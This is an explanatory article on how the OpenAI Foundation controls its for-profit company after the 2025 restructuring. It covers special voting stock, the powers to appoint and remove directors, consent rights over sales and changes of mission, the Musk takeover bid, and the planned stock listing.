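# Veto and special governance rights for a nonprofit over a for-profit AI company and its future AGI

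## How a nonprofit controls a company, and what it can lose in a restructuring

Special governance rights are legal powers that let one owner of a company decide matters that its ownership stake alone would not. A nonprofit can use them to hold a for-profit company to a mission after investors have bought most of it. The best-known case is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

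The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit called OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025, set up a for-profit business in 2019 and kept full control of it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control. In April 2025 a group of academics, campaigners and former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, and in May OpenAI's board said the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, on conditions set by the two attorneys general. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares in the business, now called OpenAI Group, and appoints all of its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

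A 26% owner cannot normally choose a whole board. Whether it can, and what other powers it has, depends first on the company's legal form.

### Charities, LLCs and public benefit corporations

A charity has no owners. Its directors hold its money and powers for a stated purpose, and they owe that purpose a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case about a charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court described "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter published in April 2025, bases much of its argument on that ruling.

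Shareholders of an ordinary company can sue directors who breach their duties. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries (for OpenAI, everyone) are too scattered to act for themselves, so state law makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing its directors' duties. Delaware's attorney general oversees OpenAI because it is incorporated there, and California's does because it keeps its charitable assets there.

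A limited liability company, or LLC, is mostly a contract. Its members write an operating agreement, in which they can name anyone as manager and change most of the duties the manager would otherwise owe. An LLC does not need a board. OpenAI's for-profit business had no board of its own, as Bloomberg Law pointed out. A separate entity owned by the nonprofit ran it.

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a stock company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. OpenAI's lawyers described this duty in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. The name causes confusion because a *California* public benefit corporation is a charity. Rose Chan Loui, who heads a centre for nonprofit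 law at UCLA, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* that the Delaware kind "is very much a private, profit-making corporation".

Directors' duty to "balance" interests is vague, and few people can enforce it. Only shareholders with a significant stake can sue a Delaware PBC for neglecting its public benefit. Not for Private Gain (2025), in a second letter dated May 2025, found no reported case of a shareholder enforcing that benefit in the decade or so since Delaware passed its PBC law.

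### The structure OpenAI built in 2019

OpenAI's founders first thought that donations would pay for the research, and they raised about $137 million in cash. By 2019 they estimated that building AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion, according to OpenAI (2024). Donors were not going to give that much, and a charity cannot sell shares in itself. So the Foundation created a for-profit subsidiary to take investors' money and restricted it by contract.

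*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how the Foundation controlled OpenAI's business. The Foundation wholly owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner of a partnership and the manager of the operating LLC below that partnership. Employees and outside investors held stakes in the partnership, and Microsoft was a minority owner of the operating LLC. Because the Foundation's board controlled OpenAI GP LLC, it could replace the chief executive or tell the business what to do.

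The Foundation's control came through the manager's role and didn't require it to own much of the company. Aprill and colleagues worked out from an entry in its tax return that its interest was 50% or less. Press reports in 2023 put it at about 2%, and Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) repeats that figure.

Keeping control also helped with tax. In a 2003 case about a hospital charity, a federal appeals court said it presumes that a partnership mainly furthers the charitable purpose when the nonprofit keeps control. Aprill and colleagues read OpenAI's paperwork as taking extra precautions to meet that standard.

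The operating agreement put the company's duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI's published statement of principles, ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". Investors accepted a warning that the company might never make a profit and that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Under a rule that OpenAI (2019) announced along with the new structure, only a minority of the Foundation's directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

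A profit cap also limited first-round investors to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the Foundation. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore earn at most $1 billion. If the stake would pay out $600 million, the investor keeps all of it and the Foundation gets nothing from the cap. If it would pay out $3 billion without the cap, the investor keeps $1 billion and the Foundation gets $2 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor keeps the full $3 billion, and the Foundation earns only what its own shares bring in.

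So the Foundation would receive money under the cap only if OpenAI was extremely successful, and only after everyone else with a claim had been paid. Later investors negotiated their caps individually. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits". OpenAI has never published the full terms, so outsiders can't tell how much the Foundation's right to returns above the cap was worth.

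The nonprofit's formal powers were strong, and in November 2023 the board used them to fire Altman. Nearly all the staff sided with him. He soon returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left. Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman seemed to be in charge "and not the board". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further and told the attorneys general that the nonprofit had become little more than a rubber stamp. The episode is relevant to anyone who treats the 2019 structure as the standard for later ones.

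### Why OpenAI and its investors wanted something simpler

OpenAI argued that its structure made it harder to raise money. In its December 2024 announcement, it said that investors wanted to back the company but, with so much capital at stake, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The following May, its lawyers wrote that many potential investors in recent rounds had declined because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. Employees also wanted shares they could understand. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, and both could offer ordinary stock. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would end up with AGI.

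One investor, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has made its terms public. On March 31, 2025, it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI together with co-investors. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had recapitalised its "economic waterfall" by about the end of the year, and $10 billion if it had not, according to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). A waterfall sets the order in which a business pays out its profits and how much each party gets. The published condition concerns this waterfall and includes nothing about who controls the company.

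OpenAI's December plan would replace its unusual profit interests with normal shares and also remove the nonprofit from control. The April letter accepted that investors might need normal shares, but said OpenAI had never explained why issuing them required ending the nonprofit's control.

Later events mostly support them. SoftBank reaffirmed its commitment when OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control, according to Altman in The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). In December, after the restructuring, SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its own share of the investment, which raised its holding to about 11% (SoftBank, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). So at least one very large investor accepted nonprofit control, but that control was narrower than the 2019 kind. The episode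 therefore does not show that investors would have paid as much for shares under the old arrangement.

In December 2024, OpenAI gave as a second reason that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The signatories replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission, but could not favour them at the mission's expense. They suspected that OpenAI wanted to remove that limit.

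Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), make a more principled version of the investors' complaint in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. They call people in the Foundation directors' position "agents without principals", because investors cannot replace them and no one can design pay that rewards them for benefiting humanity. Fried and Reiter worry that such guardians may do too much, and do it badly, whereas critics usually worry that they will give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Their example is the 2023 firing, which they say nearly wiped out the investors and eventually led some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers to leave and found potential rivals. They doubt that many companies will choose such an arrangement freely, and think OpenAI has kept it because it began as a charity supervised by two states. They concede that only two companies,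 OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, have ever had guardians whom investors could not remove, which is a small sample to generalise from.

### The six safeguards

Under the December 2024 plan, the new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would take shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Fortune reported that more than thirty people signed the April letter against the plan, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They listed six existing safeguards that OpenAI stood to lose. The table compares their assessment of the plan with the one that the letter's main drafters made in November 2025, after the outcome became public.

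| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | For safety and security decisions only |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | In part, through the Foundation's own powers and the conditions of the restructuring |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
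| A commitment to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| AGI, once OpenAI develops it, belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Yes | Unknown | Yes, but outside the company's founding document |

The first two safeguards, a duty to put the mission first and an attorney general's power to enforce it, matter most, and each is of little use without the other. The sixth, a promise in the OpenAI Charter to stop competing to build AGI in some circumstances, shows how far the mission and the business could in principle diverge.

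OpenAI assumed in its plan that the nonprofit could sell these safeguards for a good enough price, and promised to make it "one of the best resourced non-profits in history". The signatories argued that no price would be enough, because the Foundation's purpose is to make sure that AGI goes well, and no sum of money would buy it as much influence over AGI as it already had. They asked the attorneys general to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sold it to fund other good works.

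### What a conversion leaves behind

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI's board announced that the nonprofit would keep control. As in the December plan, the LLC would still become a PBC and the profit caps would still be removed. In a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Chan Loui countered that investors would hardly be fighting so hard to remove the caps if they had become irrelevant. Even so, she thought the Foundation could reasonably give them up in exchange for enough control.

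It was unclear how much control the nonprofit would get, partly because of the conversion itself. Everything that tied OpenAI's business to the mission was in the LLC's operating agreement. A corporation instead runs on its certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's default rules for corporations apply to anything the certificate doesn't cover. Any control the drafters don't copy into the certificate or a separate contract is lost, without anyone having to vote against it.

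According to the May letter, the default rules would replace OpenAI's mission-first duty with the PBC's duty to balance. They would also change the Foundation from a manager into a shareholder. Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions, but they do not manage the company. The Delaware Supreme Court has said that even a majority of the votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control". The attorneys general reach the business only through the Foundation, so they would also lose any power that the Foundation lost.

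The letter-writers argue in a footnote that firing directors who neglect the mission may not solve the problem. Suppose a director whom the Foundation elected weighs a costly safety delay against shareholders' interests and decides that the duty to balance favours the shareholders. The Foundation can fire that director, but the replacement faces the same facts under the same duty and may have to reach the same decision. This is right as a point of law, though it probably overstates the practical difficulty. A duty to balance leaves directors considerable discretion, and someone the Foundation had picked for commitment to the mission could use it in the mission's favour. The footnote does show that the power to appoint directors is separate from the duty those directors owe. A nonprofit that negotiates only for the power to appoint will still have directors who must weigh the mission against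 shareholders' interests.

Delaware law allows a company's certificate of incorporation to contain almost any provision on how the company is run, as long as it does not conflict with state law. The letter-writers therefore asked for the certificate to make the mission the directors' primary duty. They also wanted a contract giving the Foundation at least the powers it held under the operating agreement or, failing that, an equally independent means of enforcement.

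Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui for 80,000 Hours, reasonably questioned how much the Foundation would lose. He said that owners and general partners rarely dictate individual business decisions and instead get their way by threatening to replace the chief executive. If the Foundation had never used its power to direct the business, it might not lose much by giving that power up.

OpenAI's offer, in its lawyers' letter of May 15, was more specific than its public announcement. The Foundation would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. It would also have consent rights, meaning that certain decisions, such as changing the mission or selling the company, would need its prior approval. The lawyers offered no consent right over how OpenAI develops or releases its models.

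### Chan Loui's proposal

Chan Loui cared most about that right. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on May 6, 2025, the day after the reversal, she argued that a nonprofit with a minority of the shares could still control the decisions that matter to its mission. Wiblin had supposed that the Foundation, as one shareholder among several, would have to call a meeting and seek a majority, but Chan Loui said this was wrong for two reasons.

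A company can issue different types of shares, and the Foundation's could carry more votes than its stake would suggest, enough to choose the board. The Foundation could also hold a veto over the development of AI, a right to say "No, you can't go in that direction", however many shares it owned. The company could attach this veto to a special type of share, but Chan Loui thought a contract might work better, since the Foundation may one day want to sell shares and would not want to lose the veto with them.

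She presented this as a bargain both sides could accept. Investors would get ordinary shares and an end to the caps, while the Foundation would leave everyday products alone and keep its say over the next very large development and its risks. She noted that investors had already agreed to "all kinds of things" that limited their influence, so one more limit, if clearly written, should not deter them. If they or OpenAI refused even that, it would suggest that they did not intend to develop AGI in the way they claimed.

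OpenAI's history supports Chan Loui's main point that a nonprofit can control a company without majority ownership, since the Foundation had run the whole business with a stake of perhaps 2%. The veto is hard to draft because somebody has to define which decisions it covers, years ahead, for a technology that keeps changing. Chan Loui said she could not write that text without a lot of help from AI experts. She also wanted the Foundation's board to have its own experts and candid information about what the company was building, because the lack of such information was the weakness exposed in 2023. A veto is also limited to stopping or slowing a project, whereas the manager of an LLC can order the company to do something else.

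The October 2025 restructuring includes a version of both halves of her proposal. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors through a special class of stock, and its board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. At closing, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, and it also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The drafters of the April letter called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission".

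## A share class that elects the board

Most companies issue one class of stock with one vote per share, so an investor who owns a quarter of the shares has a quarter of the votes. Delaware law also allows a company, through its certificate of incorporation, to create classes of stock with different voting rights or none, and to let a single class elect some or all of the directors.

The Foundation's control of OpenAI Group depends on that freedom. That control comes from Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds and which carries the power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation's separate 26% stake is normal stock that gains and loses value like everyone else's, consistent with OpenAI's May 2025 description of its plan as "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

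### A worked example

Suppose a nonprofit owns 26 of a company's 100 shares. If each share has one vote, the other shareholders can elect the whole board without the nonprofit's support.

Founders of technology companies often keep control through shares with extra votes. If the nonprofit holds 26 of 100 shares, and each of its shares has ten votes while the others have one, it has 260 of 334 votes. That is 78%, enough to elect every director.

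The company could instead give the nonprofit a separate class of stock, perhaps a single share, and let only that class elect directors. The nonprofit's 26 ordinary shares would then have no effect on who sits on the board.

Ten-vote shares and a separate class have the same effect until someone issues or sells shares. Suppose the company issues 50 new shares to investors, and the nonprofit then sells 13 of its own to pay for grants. High-vote shares usually become ordinary shares when sold, so those 13 now carry one vote each.

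| Nonprofit's votes for directors | At the start (26 of 100 shares) | After the company issues 50 shares (26 of 150) | After the nonprofit sells 13 (13 of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26 of 100 (26%) | 26 of 150 (17%) | 13 of 150 (9%) |
| Ten votes per nonprofit share | 260 of 334 (78%) | 260 of 384 (68%) | 130 of 267 (49%) |
| Separate class elects the board | All | All | All |

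With ten-vote shares, the nonprofit keeps a comfortable majority after the new issue but loses it by selling 13 shares. If it had sold 12, it would have kept 140 of 276 votes, or 51%. Such a nonprofit cannot spend much of its wealth without risking control, and it has to guess how many shares the company will issue later. With a separate class, it can spend that wealth and still elect the board. This matters to the Foundation because its wealth is mostly OpenAI stock and it has promised $25 billion for work on health and on resilience to AI.

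### The votes needed to appoint and remove directors

The two attorneys general wrote the Foundation's powers into the state agreements of October 2025, which set the conditions of the restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. The board can also remove them, but the word "sole" applies only to appointment. The Delaware attorney general's announcement (Delaware News, 2025) has the same difference in wording.

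*Not for Private Gain* reports that OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation allows two ways of removing a director. The Foundation can remove one by a vote of its own board, and shareholders can remove one by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. Appointing a director requires only the Foundation's decision. The California agreement sets no special majority for that decision, and Delaware's default rule is a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum.

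On its website, OpenAI mentions only the Foundation's power to remove directors, saying that it "can replace directors at any time". Shareholders can also remove directors, but it would be hard without the Foundation's support, because removal takes two-thirds of all votes. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favor. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could block a removal by siding with the Foundation.

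A successful removal would also only create a vacancy, which the Foundation alone can fill. On a board of nine, the other shareholders could remove three directors a year, but the Foundation would choose all three replacements. Not for Private Gain still objects that investors could single out and remove directors who seem too devoted to the mission. A director who knows this might be a little more careful to keep investors happy, even if nobody ever calls a vote.

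Because of the removal rule, the Foundation's ordinary shares still have some bearing on control in the worked example. If the Foundation sells some of them, it keeps all of its power to appoint directors but becomes less able to protect them from removal. If it held 13 of 150 shares, holders of 73% of the other shares could remove a director over its objection, compared with 90% at the start.

Class N may consist of a single share. Logan Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the certificate authorises 17,870,000,001 common shares. The one share above the round number may be the Foundation's Class N share, though this is a guess based on the total.

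Other shareholders cannot amend the certificate to weaken Class N without the Foundation's consent, but the Foundation's own board can give up the stock. The board must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to an amendment that removes the Class N rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but not the power to veto the decision.

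In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the control rights were about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC. He also asked what would happen if Altman wanted the Foundation to give up its Class N shares. The question is fair because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

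### Choosing directors is not instructing them

Tyler Whitmer, a litigator and co-author of the Not for Private Gain letters, explained the main limit of this kind of control in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* in May 2025. He said the nonprofit had its "hand on the lever" under the old structure, but in a corporation it would only help choose who had that control.

Whitmer gives the example of a model that looks unsafe and that OpenAI is about to release. As manager of the LLC, the Foundation could stop the release itself, but as a shareholder that elects directors, it can only choose people who it hopes will do so.

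If they don't, the Foundation has to act in stages. Its board must find out about the release and vote to replace some of OpenAI Group's directors. The new directors must then meet and order the company's managers to stop. A determined Foundation board could do all this in days, since it does not need to call a shareholders' meeting. But a company can release a model faster than that, and the new directors would have to decide for themselves, under their own legal duties, whether to stop it.

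The same applies to firing the chief executive. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman itself. In a corporation that decision normally belongs to the company's board, so the Foundation would first need directors at OpenAI Group willing to make it. Mowshowitz would have liked the Foundation to be able to appoint and fire the chief executive directly.

Delaware courts distinguish the power to elect directors from the power to instruct them. In *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005), a shareholder in one company sought the records of a second company, in which the first held about 45% of the stock. He could have them only if the first company could obtain them through its control of the second. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the first company's voting power was not enough. The second company's directors had duties to all of its shareholders and did not have to do what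 the largest one wanted.

That case was about access to records, and Class N gives the Foundation far more power over the board than a 45% stake would, so the case does not settle what the Foundation can make OpenAI Group do. But it suggests that the Foundation was wise to get a separate contract even for information. Under the California agreement, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what the Foundation needs.

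Wiblin points out that owners usually get their way by threatening dismissal. This works in ordinary business, but the threat is least useful in an emergency, when there may be no time to carry it out. For model releases, the state agreements partly fill this gap by giving the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee an approval right that does not depend on Class N.

### How a takeover bid led to the idea

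OpenAI's December 2024 plan included no special voting stock. On February 10, 2025, Elon Musk, backed by other investors, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's interest in the business. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and now owned a competitor, xAI.

Altman publicly replied "no thank you" to Musk's offer. Chan Loui pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod: Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party* that the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, not to Altman, and that the board had to make it at arm's length from the company he ran. She also thought that OpenAI had made rival bids possible by announcing that it would compensate the nonprofit for its interest. The board could refuse Musk's offer, but it needed reasons, such as doubts about his money or about what he would do to the mission.

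A week after the bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, and gave fending off an unsolicited takeover as a possible motive. Under the December plan, a bidder could have bought most of the shares from employees and investors and elected its own board. If the nonprofit alone elects the directors, a bidder who buys every other share still has to persuade the nonprofit to appoint even one.

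OpenAI may not have needed this defence under its old structure. Professor Dorff, a legal scholar quoted in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, thought the nonprofit would not have to sell even in a "Revlon moment", when Delaware law requires a board selling control of a company to seek the best price for its shareholders. He said a PBC's directors might also be able to turn down a buyer who would abandon the company's social aims, but no court has ruled on this. The December plan would therefore have replaced a fairly strong defence with an untested one, and special voting rights made up for the loss.

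This history allows a less flattering view of Class N. The Financial Times noted that companies commonly use such rights to "entrench the power of founders". Not for Private Gain adds that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company first, Class N mainly strengthens those directors against big shareholders such as Microsoft. In that case, it would do little for the mission.

The origin of this power doesn't determine how the Foundation will use it. By May, OpenAI (2025) was proposing to California's attorney general that the Foundation have the power to appoint the board, and in October both attorneys general made this a condition of their approval. They also recorded that the people who hold the power have a legal duty to the mission, unlike founders with high-vote shares.

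### What control is worth

Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position inside OpenAI "in a way priceless", but Musk's bid gave it a public price. Press reports had suggested that the nonprofit would get $30 billion to $40 billion under the December plan, and Musk offered more than twice that. Chan Loui said the bid set a kind of floor, because OpenAI would now have to show why a lower figure was fair.

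The difference of roughly $60 billion is not the price of control alone, because Musk was bidding for the nonprofit's whole interest in the business, including its right to profits above the investors' caps. A competitor might also pay extra to acquire a rival or disrupt its plans.

OpenAI's value was also changing quickly. SoftBank was then discussing an investment that valued the company at $260 billion. At that price, a plain 26% stake, the size the Foundation eventually received, would have been worth about $68 billion, or $30 billion less than Musk's offer. By this calculation, control and the above-cap profits were together worth roughly $30 billion to Musk's group, though outsiders can't tell how much of that was for control.

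In October 2025, the Foundation received shares worth $130 billion, based on a company valuation of $500 billion. That was more than Musk had offered, and the Foundation did not have to sell control to get it. Since February, OpenAI's value had roughly doubled, and so had the percentage that the nonprofit was in line to receive.

Critics compare the $130 billion with what the Foundation gave up. Mowshowitz argues that investors gained at least $250 billion at the Foundation's expense, and perhaps more than $500 billion. He cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps let investors take about $272 billion in total, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. The table applies that estimate to three possible values for the company. It leaves out the nonprofit's small direct stake before the restructuring and the warrant it received afterwards.

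| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |

The two arrangements pay the Foundation the same amount if OpenAI is worth about $368 billion. Below that value the Foundation is better off with shares, and above it the investors gain from the change. If OpenAI is as successful as its leaders expect, the exchange will cost the Foundation a lot of money.

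The result depends heavily on Levine's figure, which Mowshowitz considers too low. The figure also dates from about a year before the restructuring, and OpenAI raised more money in between. If investors' caps added up to $370 billion by October 2025, the old right and the new shares would have been worth the same at a $500 billion valuation. In 80,000 Hours' November 2025 interview *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, Whitmer said the attorneys general had hired independent financial advisers to confirm that the deal was fair to the nonprofit. OpenAI hasn't published the caps or the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders can't check whether it was.

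The warrant gives the charity back some of the gains from great success, but *Not for Private Gain* argues that it also gives the charity a financial reason to want fast growth, even though part of the charity's job is to slow the company down when necessary.

By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If that was still a 26% stake, the whole company was worth about $770 billion. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, but has not said whether its own contribution would come from new shares or from existing ones, including the Foundation's. If the Foundation supplied the full 5%, its stake would fall from 26% to 21%, but its power to appoint directors would not change.

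### Investors and the planned listing

That last feature worries some people on investors' behalf. Shareholders often accept a controlling owner because the owner has money at risk alongside them. A founder with high-vote shares loses a fortune too if the share price collapses. The holder of Class N need not own any other stock, so it may have no money at risk.

Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (July 2026), warned that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still control the board. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. The California agreement supports their claim, since it makes control depend only on holding Class N. The Foundation also has to put its mission ahead of the share price. If it sold its stake, it could therefore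 make a decision that loses public investors money without losing any itself.

The coalition wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share offerings. It asked the SEC to pause OpenAI's listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully discloses these risks and what they could cost investors. Aguilar and Bracy say no charity of this kind has taken a company it controls public. They also point out that the certificate doesn't define the "safety and security decisions" the Foundation has authority over. California's attorney general, they add, has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They fear the SEC is moving in the opposite direction, because it has proposed lighter disclosure rules for companies that list at higher valuations.

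The coalition campaigned to hold OpenAI to its charitable duties, so protecting investors is probably not its only aim. Its request is still reasonable, because investors who know in advance that a charity can override their interests can pay less for the shares or not buy them, and will have a weaker complaint if the charity later does so.

A Foundation without a financial stake might even serve the mission better, because it would have no reason to worry about the share price when deciding whether a director had taken enough care over safety. But it would also be closer to the kind of guardian Fried and Reiter fear, one that nobody can discipline.

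US stock exchanges accept special voting stock, and OpenAI would not be unusual in having it. Anthropic's listing documents create five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The exchanges also exempt a company from some rules on independent directors if one owner holds more than half the votes for its board. OpenAI Group could probably qualify for this exemption, but the state agreements require a majority of independent directors anyway.

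OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents to the SEC in June 2026. It had not decided on the timing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on the filing, which came a week after Anthropic's (Dina 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). By September, press reports pointed to a listing in 2027 or sooner, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion.

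A listing would not automatically end Class N. But companies usually rewrite their certificate before they go public, and that would be the natural time to change Class N, if the Foundation agreed.

As of September 2026, OpenAI Group had not amended its certificate since the restructuring, and the Foundation still held its Class N stock. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that the Foundation's powers over the board and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. It also called for the Foundation to publish any approval it gives for changes made as part of the listing. A confidential filing keeps the proposed terms from the public at first, but OpenAI must publish them before it can sell shares.

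## Vetoes over sales, new shares and changes of mission

The Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time, but it can't always undo what they have already done. If they sign a binding agreement to sell the company, their replacements must honor it. The Foundation therefore has consent rights over a few decisions of this kind.

Paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum lists six actions that require the Foundation's written approval for as long as it holds Class N stock.

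### The six actions

A company can escape its mission by rewriting its purpose, selling its assets to someone who doesn't share that purpose, diluting the vote of whoever protects the mission, or merging into a company where that vote doesn't exist. Each item on the list blocks at least one of these routes.

| OpenAI Group needs approval to | Escape route this blocks |
|---|---|
| Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines | Loosening the board's own rules without touching the certificate |
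| Amend Article III of its certificate, which states the mission | Rewriting the purpose |
| Agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets | Selling the business |
| Issue more Class N stock | Diluting the vote within Class N |
| Issue or create other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for Class B stock | Diluting the vote with a rival class |
| Amend the certificate or bylaws, including by merger, in a way that "disproportionately and adversely" affects the holder of Class N | Cancelling the vote or merging it away |

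Under Delaware's default rules, a PBC can change or drop its public benefit if its board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock agree. Without a veto, the Foundation's 26% stake would not be enough to block this.

Musk's company xAI quietly dropped a public commitment. It incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023. Nevada law then required it to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI ended its benefit corporation status about a year later, in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. CNBC reported the change only the following year, based on state records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. xAI had no nonprofit parent that could have vetoed the change,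 and neither report mentions anyone outside the company who had to agree to it.

At OpenAI Group, the Foundation's veto over changes to Article III protects the mission statement. According to *Not for Private Gain*, the same article says directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, so the company also needs the Foundation's approval to weaken that rule.

In start-up finance, a "Deemed Liquidation Event" usually means a takeover rather than a bankruptcy. It typically covers a merger that leaves existing shareholders with less than half the votes, or a sale of nearly everything the company owns. The memorandum adds any sale of "material assets", so OpenAI Group might need approval to sell a single large division. It needs that approval before signing, so a buyer can't use a signed contract to pressure the Foundation.

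The two vetoes over new stock protect the Foundation's power to choose the board. If the Foundation held the only Class N share and the company issued two more to investors, the investors could outvote the Foundation two to one in the class that elects the directors. Creating another class with its own board seats would have a similar effect.

OpenAI Group can create more Class B shares, and pay for acquisitions with them, without the Foundation's approval. This exception is puzzling because it would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no vote on directors, yet only the Foundation can appoint directors. Class B holders may have a nominal vote so that they can take part in removing directors, since Delaware's default rule limits removal to shareholders who can vote in director elections. If so, selling Class B shares for cash in a stock market listing would still need the Foundation's approval,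 because the exception for issuing them covers only acquisitions and similar deals.

These vetoes do not protect the Foundation's financial stake. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all the money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 22.3%. Assuming one vote per share, the other shareholders could then remove a director over the Foundation's objection with about 86% of their votes instead of 90%.

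The reference to mergers matters because a merger can replace a company's whole certificate. Delaware courts have held that a right to vote on amendments does not cover mergers unless the text includes them. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred shareholders won the right to vote on a merger because their certificate included the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

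The memorandum mentions mergers in the veto over harmful changes to Class N, but not in the veto over changes to the mission. OpenAI Group might therefore try to adopt a different mission by merging with a company it had set up itself, while keeping Class N as it was. The Foundation would have to argue that this was still an amendment to Article III, or that the merger counted as a Deemed Liquidation Event. The full documents may close this gap, since the memorandum only summarizes the vetoes and leaves the details to "definitive documents".

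The veto over the governance guidelines is the hardest to assess. Such guidelines usually cover matters like board committees and directors' independence, and a board can normally rewrite them on its own. The memorandum requires OpenAI to have "robust" guidelines but specifies little of their content, so the veto's usefulness depends on the guidelines OpenAI adopted.

### Where to write a veto

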